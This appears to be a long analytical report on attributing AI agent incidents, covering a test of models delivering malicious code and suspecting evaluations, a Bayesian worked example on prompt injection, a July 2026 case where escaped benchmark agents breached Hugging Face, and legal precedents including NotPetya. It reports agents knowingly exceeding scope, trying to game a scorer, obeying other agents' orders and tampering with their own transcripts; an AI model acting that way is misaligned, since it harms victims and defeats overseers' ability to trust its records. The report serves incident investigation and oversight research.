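Järviniemi and colleagues measured both kinds of suspicion in a wider test of eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, the main reason in its chain of thought when it stopped before doing so, and how often it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

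| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
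| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mainly stopped when it ran into obstacles and might go further in an easier setting. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually recognised that its tool results were made up. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the main results of the incident replays.

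Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that the models had not trained on. AISI says its own results cannot separate the two explanations, which seems right.

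Investigators can use only runs in which the model never mentions a test. Anthropic did this for the main case studies in another audit but warned that it was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested.

Models also sometimes suspect that they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A remark in a transcript about being in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that the model was in one, and AISI advises evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning contains such a remark.

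### Incidents that nobody can replay

If an agent used live websites, its run can't be repeated exactly because the pages may have changed, and repeating an attack on a real maintainer would be wrong anyway. A language model can simulate the websites' replies, as in AISI's replays, but the simulation may affect the result. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 concluded from a security certificate that it must be talking to the real GitHub. In another, it concluded that the whole site was fake.

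Technical limits can also hide misbehaviour. In AISI's wider test, 153 of Opus 4.8's 200 runs filled the context window before reaching the turn limit, so its 8% misbehaviour rate may be too low.

Even faithful replays show only how often a model misbehaves. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite earlier work that treats the unpredictability of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. If a model attacks in 60% of replays, investigators know that it is prone to attack in that situation, but the original attack may have had a cause that the replays rarely reproduce.

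All of this requires that investigators can still run the model. Anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking's weights and repeat the blocked-commit experiment, but an outside victim could not normally obtain the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in one of Anthropic's break-ins, or the internal research model involved in another. AISI had unusually good access, including the full chain of thought for every model it analysed, and it agreed with Anthropic that a small number of researchers at each organisation could read unredacted transcripts. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of Mythos 5's reasoning, but testing a new explanation would still require access to the same version of the model.

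## Weighing the three explanations: a worked example

Logs, stored documents and reruns can point to different causes, and Bayes' rule is one way to combine the evidence. The case below and its probabilities are invented.

A company uses an AI agent to read customers' emails and draft replies. One night the agent changes the delivery addresses in 200 customer records, which it had no reason to touch. The decision to change them may have come from the agent itself (malfunction), from a member of staff who told it to (misuse), or from an outsider who broke in or fed it instructions (attack). The method requires explanations that cannot be true together, so the investigators ask only where the decision came from, since it had one origin even though many things may have contributed to the damage.

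### Bayes' rule and the arithmetic

Investigators start with a probability for each explanation. When they make a finding, they estimate how probable that finding would be under each explanation. These estimates are called likelihoods. The investigators then multiply each starting probability by the matching likelihood and divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 100%.

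Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a child in an abuse case who rocks back and forth, as only 3% of children who have not been abused do. If 3% of abused children also rock, the rocking is no evidence of abuse, however rare it is.

In the mail-agent case, the investigators start with 60% for malfunction, 15% for misuse and 25% for attack. They make three findings:

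1. Every change used the agent's own credential, from its usual machine. This is what they would expect from malfunction or misuse, but they think half of outside attackers would have used another machine or a stolen password.
2. The agent's context contained an email from outside with instructions addressed to the agent. Such an email would rarely be there by coincidence.
3. The agent no longer alters records when they rerun it without that email. The likelihoods for this finding assume that the email was there.

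| | Malfunction | Misuse by staff | Attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Likelihood of the credential finding | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | |
| Product | 0.570 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.830 |
| **Probability so far** | **69%** | **16%** | **15%** | |
| Likelihood of the email | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 | |
| Product | 0.01140 | 0.00675 | 0.07500 | 0.09315 |
| **Probability so far** | **12%** | **7%** | **81%** | |
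| Likelihood of the rerun result | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Product | 0.000570 | 0.000675 | 0.060000 | 0.061245 |
| **Final probability** | **1%** | **1%** | **98%** | |

The 69%, for example, is 0.570 divided by 0.830. Each new likelihood multiplies the previous product, which avoids rounding errors.

Readers can easily confuse the probability of the email given an attack (60%) with the probability of an attack given the email (81%). The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, tells experts to report how much more probable their observations would be under one account than under the other, and to let the court decide which account is true. AI investigators could likewise report that the email is 30 times as probable under attack as under malfunction, and let readers apply their own starting probabilities.

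### If the email is gone

Suppose the company deletes stored emails after 30 days and the investigators arrive on day 31. They cannot find the planted email or compare runs with and without it. Only the credential finding is left, so malfunction remains the most likely explanation, at 69%. The same attack is now classified as a malfunction because of a retention setting. The company will probably rewrite the agent's instructions, and the outsider can still send another email.

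Routine deletion is not evidence for any of the explanations, because it would have happened anyway. But if only that night's emails are missing, somebody may have deleted them to hide what happened. If the likelihood of such selective deletion is 0.05 under malfunction and 0.30 under either misuse or attack, the probabilities become 27% for malfunction, 38% for misuse and 35% for attack.

A longer retention period would help only with material the company stores. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, points out that an injection on somebody else's web page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

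### Changing the starting probabilities

The 25% for attack was a guess, and published counts could justify very different figures. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of incidents involving AI agents. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, which would put attack at 14%. Only two of the 72 (3%) were prompt injections. By contrast, *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, attributes 716 of 1,205 reported data breaches (59%) to malicious or criminal activity.

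The agent incidents are the closer comparison, but that count probably understates attacks. If the email in the invented case had been deleted, the case would have been counted as an incident without an attacker. The count also leaves out malicious owners, so it is little help in estimating misuse.

The next table shows the probability of attack for different starting values, with malfunction always starting at four times the probability of misuse.

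| Starting probability of attack | Email deleted | Email found, no reruns | Email found and reruns done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 11% | 59% |
| 3% | 2% | 28% | 82% |
| 14% | 8% | 67% | 96% |
| 25% | 15% | 81% | 98% |
| 59% | 43% | 95% | over 99% |

With all three findings, attack is more likely than not if its starting probability is above about 0.7%. Without the reruns, that threshold rises to about 7.5%. If the email is gone, malfunction remains more likely than attack until attack's starting probability reaches about 60%. The Australian figure is just below that, and results in 46% for malfunction and 43% for attack. Investigators who have lost their best records should therefore publish results for a range of starting probabilities, because their conclusion depends heavily on which one they use.

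### Weak points in the calculation

The likelihoods are guesses too. In the count by Wang and colleagues, only two of the ten incidents with an attacker were prompt injections, so 0.60 may overstate the chance that an attack leaves a planted email. But an agent that reads strangers' mail is unusually exposed to this kind of attack. Lowering the figure to 0.20 cuts the probability of attack after the email from 81% to 58%, but the probability after the reruns only from 98% to 94%.

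The likelihoods for the reruns depend on how many reruns the investigators did. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five models on them with and without the blamed cause. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs when that cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. Suppose the mail agent alters records in a quarter of runs whether or not the email is there. Five reruns without the email would then have a 24% chance of showing no harm, so a likelihood of 0.05 under malfunction would be much too low. Using 0.24 for both malfunction and misuse lowers the probability of attack to 93%.

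How they remove the email also matters. For injections, Wang and colleagues replace the planted text with neutral text of the same length in the same place, so that only the instructions change.

Investigators could check their estimates against incidents with known causes. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends testing experts on cases where the testers know the expected answer, preferably without telling the experts they are being tested. A company could stage 50 incidents with its mail agent, plant emails in half of them, and see how often its investigators identify the cause correctly.

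Counting related findings as if they were independent can make an investigator overconfident. At the trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one such natural death at 1 in 8,543 and multiplied it by itself to get 1 in 73 million. But shared genes or surroundings might have put both children at risk. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. In the mail-agent case, if an investigator found a second copy of the email on the mail server and applied the same likelihoods again, the probability of attack would rise from 81% to 99% without any new information. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which findings depend on which. Here an arrow would run from the email to the reruns.

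An employee who told the agent to alter the records might also plant evidence by sending it a suspicious email from outside as a decoy. If dishonest employees did this as often as real attackers leave such an email, misuse would lead attack by 48% to 45% before the reruns. The reruns would help, because removing a decoy does not remove the employee's own instruction. With the same rerun likelihoods as before, attack would rise to 87% and misuse would fall to 12%. However, if the employee had sent the working instructions from an outside address, the reruns would not reveal the employee's role, and the investigators would blame an outsider.

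Finally, the true explanation may not be on the list. An administrator setting the agent's permissions might have pointed its routine updates at the wrong table, in which case nobody ordered the harm and the agent worked correctly. Wang and colleagues found a headline attributing the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, although the broadcaster's own investigation found human error. Bayes' rule would still divide 100% of the probability among the three listed explanations. If administrator error is added with a starting probability of 10%, and it fits the credential finding as well as malfunction does, the probability of malfunction in the missing-email case drops from 69% to 61%.

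Investigators with a background in security may do the opposite and list only kinds of attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want every list of causes to include the possibility that the model worked as built and caused harm without being attacked.

### The most probable cause and legal proof

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars who favour a mathematical reading put that threshold at 50%, and the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, at perhaps 95%. On this reading, the 69% for malfunction would meet the civil standard, and the 98% for attack would meet both.

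English judges are wary of putting percentages on past events. In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a case about a fire at a recycling centre, the Court of Appeal called the practice "illusory" because a past event either happened or did not. Defenders of the mathematics reply that the percentage describes how strongly the evidence supports a belief. That answers the court's objection well, but it does not make a figure based on guesses more reliable.

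The court was also concerned about treating the least unlikely cause as proved. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985), about a ship that sank in calm seas. Her owners claimed on their insurance, suggesting that she had hit a submarine. The trial judge thought this extremely improbable, but accepted it after rejecting the insurers' theory of wear and tear. The House of Lords held that a judge may instead conclude that the cause remains in doubt and that the party who had to prove it has failed. Elimination was unreliable partly because the ship lay too deep for a diver to examine the hole, and a deleted email can leave a similar gap in the evidence.

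Courts can still rank possible causes. In *Ide v ATB Sales Ltd and Another* (2008), the Court of Appeal allowed a judge to accept the most probable of three causes, provided that there were no other possible causes and the chosen one was not improbable. In the recycling-centre case, the judge had blamed a cigarette dropped by an electrician, and the appeal court upheld that finding because the evidence supported it. But the court rejected the idea that a cause becomes probable in law merely because the alternatives are much less likely.

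The 69% for malfunction is also weak as proof because most of it comes from the 60% that the investigators assumed before they looked at any evidence. Legal scholars discuss a similar case, in which an unidentified bus hits a pedestrian in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. Many people think the pedestrian should not win a lawsuit against the company on that figure alone, although it is well above 50%. Some scholars call this a prejudice against statistics. Others argue that a court should expect more evidence about the particular accident. This second view seems better when a company could have kept the email and did not.

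Judges sometimes use a rough version of starting probabilities. A passage quoted in *Jonathan Smyth v St Andrew's Insurance Plc*, a case about a fire, suggests that a more serious allegation is less likely to be true and may need stronger evidence, though the original judgment containing the passage stresses that this is not a fixed rule. An employer who accuses an employee of sabotage could therefore need better evidence than one who blames a software fault.

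Even if a court accepts that an outsider's email caused the changes, it may still have to decide whether the agent should have resisted. In replications where agents encountered untrusted instructions, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in 28% of runs. None of the five models did harm when the software required the user's confirmation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes. Even if the probability of an attack is 98%, other causes may also have contributed, such as a model that was easy to mislead or a company that let a mail agent change addresses without asking anyone.

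## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attacker was a group of its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test. Neither company linked the intrusion to the agents from its own records alone.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder uploaded a dataset that exploited flaws in the company's processing software, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

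Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its later reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, recovered from logs that the agent left on a code sandbox. Victims rarely get such a record. It starts two days before the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, so it includes preparations that the company's own logs would have missed.

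But a list of actions does not show who started an agent or what they told it to do. Hugging Face said it did not know whether the model was a jailbroken hosted one or an unrestricted one with public weights. Both possibilities assume that somebody had aimed the model at Hugging Face, when in fact a developer's test had got out. The assumption is understandable, since Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

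Fortune (2026) reports that every destructive command in the log that the agent sent to Hugging Face's cloud services used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. This is evidence against vandalism, but a spy would also have reason to be this careful, so Hugging Face could not have inferred from it that the intrusion was a test.

### Why hosted models would not analyse the attack

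Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading AI models hosted by other companies. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code, which looks the same whether the attacker or the victim submits it.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face did not name the providers it had tried first. If OpenAI was one of them, Hugging Face had submitted its evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

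METR ran into the same blocks two weeks later, when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study the incident. OpenAI turned them off for METR, which called this crucial to its work. OpenAI has also let Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. The programme helps only defenders who join before they need it, so it is safer to follow Hugging Face's advice and have a capable model ready to run in-house. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

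### How OpenAI made the link

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report dates this to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its research servers. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Hugging Face had locked the agents out on 13 July, and by 19 July they were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. If they had stopped when they were locked out, the Hugging Face case might have been treated as an attack by unknown people for much longer.

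The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI's report more cautiously says that a connection was possible because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. This is the better reading, because some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used had leaked onto the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account, which made a coincidence unlikely.

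The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because an outsider could have broken into OpenAI first and attacked Hugging Face from there. Only OpenAI had the transcripts that recorded its agents deciding to attack and carrying out the attack.

| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder do? | About 17,600 actions, most of which failed | The same campaign from the agents' side, with some gaps |
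| Which models took part? | Unknown | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents took part? | A "swarm" of unknown size | About 700 |
| What had people told them to do? | Unknown | Solve ExploitGym tasks |
| Why did the activity die down? | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | Many agents had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish |

As the last row shows, a victim could easily misjudge its own defences. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, but METR found that every leading coordinator of the attack had stopped running more than a day earlier.

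OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the two models had been running without the guardrails that might normally limit their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI at first called the stronger model a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after completing its review, and did so on 26 August.

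### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR published its own report the same day. Two of its staff, together with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
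3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate agents work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The others resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. The agents had set up the board on Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

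METR did not have most of this evidence at first. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. When METR sampled messages about the attack, it found that most of their writers were missing from its set of transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. If the investigation had ended as planned, METR would have relied on a minority of the evidence, chosen by the company under investigation. It would also have missed the agents' successful tampering with their own records, which it discovered only on the third visit.

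Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that these agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. One analysis agent described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. Its totals are therefore less certain than the passages its staff checked themselves.

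### Instructions and motive

METR found no sign that anybody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. All or nearly all of the agents began with an ExploitGym task. Their instructions were to break into a particular program using one particular flaw, with a warning that any other method would fail. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack a practice target, so the harm to Hugging Face was not misuse.

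Many of the tasks could not be done. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. However, they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked. METR's analysis agents sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of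 other attempts, and 21 cited helping their peers. Many gave more than one reason. METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check the agents expected, so the answers they already had would have passed, and they did not need the attack even to cheat.

This changes how to read OpenAI's 21 July statement that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The agents had the answers and could have stopped there if a solution was all they wanted. They were also trying to deceive whatever was marking them, which gave them a reason to continue and to interfere with their own records.

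The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions, which makes this misalignment rather than a mistake. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. METR found one agent that refused to join and another that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. The second agent's reasoning is consistent with the simulated commands in Hugging Face's log, but it does not prove that other agents had the same motive. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a person, but none did.

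Agents on the board also gave each other orders. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An investigator who had only the first agent's transcript could have mistaken that message for an outsider's prompt injection. The wider collection shows that the messages came from other OpenAI agents. A researcher told METR that the agents' training in teamwork might explain why they followed such orders, but METR's terms did not allow it to investigate this.

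METR could not test its account of the motives on the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. METR therefore could not find out whether the model would still attack if its task were solvable, or if there were no message board. The stated motives come from reasoning text, and such text misled Anthropic when it first explained its own models' break-ins.

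Locking away a model that has just broken into two companies is defensible, but the weights still exist, and OpenAI could allow supervised reruns on isolated machines. Its own tests suggest they would be informative. OpenAI says that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the system prompt and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. It did not name the model.

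### Altered transcripts

Some agents altered parts of their own records. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7% of those it examined. The changes it saw were small, obvious experiments. When the agents reasoned about these changes, they considered the automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR rarely found agents trying to deceive people.

The 7% is probably an underestimate, because METR's search missed at least one known case. The search may also have missed more skilful tampering, which would be harder to find. METR thinks this is unlikely, because it would expect to have also seen some attempts of intermediate skill, but could not rule it out.

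An investigator therefore cannot treat an agent's transcript as proof of what the agent did, even if a hash chain shows that nobody changed it after it was recorded. The best check is a record that the agent could not reach, such as the victim's logs or network logs. The agents' reasoning was also useful in this case, because it sometimes described the tampering openly and METR found no evidence that the agents had manipulated it.

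OpenAI's report appears to contradict METR on this point. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are different from the record METR received, but neither report explains the difference. OpenAI should settle this, because a monitor that relies on altered records could miss the next incident.

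METR's transcripts were also incomplete. METR estimates that they contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some had ended early, and others had lost material when the agents' software environments reset. METR never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message from the board, but agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that hosted it by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

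Hugging Face's findings have similar limits. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not mean that no data left the company.

### Who set the limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, agreed on the questions, and could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. These terms give a company a lot of influence over a report about its own failure, even if the company never asks for a false statement.

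METR says it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says that OpenAI was very forthcoming and made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text, and that the arrangement sets a strong precedent.

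METR's reply is fairly convincing on the redactions, because readers can at least see where most of the important ones are. One redaction removed details of how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. The reply is weaker on scope, because METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled earlier signs of trouble. Anyone deciding how much responsibility OpenAI bears would need answers to those questions. OpenAI's report addresses several of them, but METR did not see it before publication and did not check it.

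### The earlier warnings

OpenAI's reviews found that the trouble began months earlier. Its agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April and first left a message there for other agents on 12 May. The next day, an agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file it needed, using someone's leaked access token. The table below draws on OpenAI's technical report and its summary of 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
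|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the board's significance |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, where they had already gained administrator control | Staff took the server offline, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt it |
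| 7–8 July | Began new evaluation runs, then regained internet access and started another message board | OpenAI had approved the restart on 7 July |

In the July repair, the staff treated the incident mainly as a security fault. They closed the routes the agents had used, and the rebuilt server started without the old messages. But the agents still had impossible tasks and very large computing budgets, and they soon found another route. If the staff had also asked why the agents were breaking into the server, they might have changed the test before restarting it.

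Some of this is hindsight, because suspicious activity is normal in a test where thousands of agents are trying to hack things, and the people who saw the message board in May were apparently not those who dealt with the outage in July. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors after studying this incident, so their success on it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new one.

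### An attack, a malfunction or a foreseeable result

Hugging Face was right to treat the intrusion as an attack. Someone else's software had entered its servers without permission and taken credentials. The company had to fix the flaws and replace the credentials whoever was behind it, so this work was still necessary after OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI treats the incident as a malfunction. Its technical report calls it "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", and the report's summary describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". The evidence supports this classification, but the word "outlier" makes the incident sound more like bad luck than it was.

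Critics assign more responsibility to the people who designed the test. Melanie Mitchell has remarked that an AI system told to hack will hack, and California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI chose to run the agents without its usual safeguards, gave them tasks that it had never seen a model solve and let some of them work for days. Each choice had a reason, since a company cannot measure a model's full abilities while blocking it from using them. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

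The critics' case is strongest from 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents in this evaluation had taken administrator control of a server they were supposed to use only for installing software. OpenAI restarted the evaluation two days later. It could have foreseen that the agents might break out again, even without predicting that Hugging Face would be the next target.

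## NotPetya and the war exclusion

Whether an insurer pays for a cyberattack can depend on how its policy classifies the attack. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of computers at Merck, an American drug company. Most of the insurers that later fought Merck in court refused to pay because they considered the attack a hostile act by Russia, and their policies excluded such acts. The dispute lasted until January 2024, and the courts never decided whether Russia was responsible.

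### How NotPetya spread and whom governments blamed

Companies doing business in Ukraine used the accounting program M.E. Doc to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. Merck's internal investigation, quoted in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), found that attackers had broken into the vendor's source code and update system before 14 April 2017. They hid entry points in the updates, which a Merck server in Ukraine downloaded when it automatically checked for new versions. As with Amazon's Q extension, the victim received the malicious code in an official update.

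NotPetya struck on 27 June and infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's network within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and over 40,000 in the end. It encrypted data and displayed a ransom demand, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. But no decryption key existed, according to *What is Hostile or Warlike*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Kennedys, so the demand was a disguise for sabotage. According to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*, the malware reached at least 64 countries and reportedly did more than $10 billion of damage.

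By January 2018 the CIA had concluded that Russia's military was behind NotPetya, according to a Washington Post article that Kennedys cites. The White House then publicly called the attack "part of the Kremlin's ongoing effort to destabilize Ukraine". K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) describes this statement as a departure from past US policy. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance also blamed Russia, and Denmark, Latvia, Sweden and Finland supported them. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. Kroll, a consultant for Merck's insurers, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely organised NotPetya.

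This attribution is much stronger than most cyberattacks receive, but weaker than the number of governments behind it suggests, because allies share intelligence and their statements may rest on the same evidence. An indictment is also only an accusation. NotPetya hit Russian companies too, including the oil producer Rosneft, but that is only weak evidence against Russian responsibility, since self-spreading malware can easily hit its makers' own side. Merck disputed the attribution and argued that the attack was a form of ransomware.

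### Merck v. ACE American

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which provided up to $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. An all-risks policy covers every cause of loss that it does not exclude, and these policies expressly treated the corruption of computer data and software as physical damage. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. According to Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck, Merck sued over 30 insurers in 2018, and more than 20 had settled by May 2023. When the appeal court heard the case, eight insurers were still disputing $699,475,000, about 40% of the total cover.

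The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or sovereign power, by military, naval or air forces, or by an agent of any of these. They therefore had to prove both that such an actor was responsible and that the attack was a hostile or warlike action. Evidence about Russia's role could establish the first point but not necessarily the second.

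In December 2021 the trial court ruled for Merck without a trial, as courts can when no disputed fact would change the result. The judge found that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything remotely similar. Both sides knew that cyberattacks, some of them by states, were becoming more common, yet the insurers had kept the old wording. Merck could therefore reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only "traditional forms of warfare".

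The appeal court upheld that result on 1 May 2023. It began with the usual rules for insurance disputes in New Jersey:

1. The policyholder shows that the loss falls within the policy's basic cover.
2. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies.
3. The court reads the exclusion narrowly, and if the wording is ambiguous, it chooses the meaning that favours cover.

Merck's loss was within the basic cover because the malware had corrupted its data. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, so their case depended on "hostile", which they took to mean any government act showing ill will or a desire to harm. The court found this reading much too broad. In its view, the exclusion required military action, and NotPetya was an attack on a non-military company that supplied accounting software to non-military customers. That was enough to decide the case "regardless of whether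 the attack was instigated by a private actor" or a government. The court mentioned the argument over attribution only in a footnote.

Earlier cases supported this reading. Courts had applied war exclusions to injuries from Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, and to a fire at a milk plant near Saigon caused by a drifting military flare. They had refused to apply the exclusions to an airliner that hijackers blew up, or to a hotel damaged during factional violence in Beirut. The appeal court concluded that similar wording had always required a clear connection to war, or at least to a military action or objective. It declined to define which cyberattacks might have such a connection.

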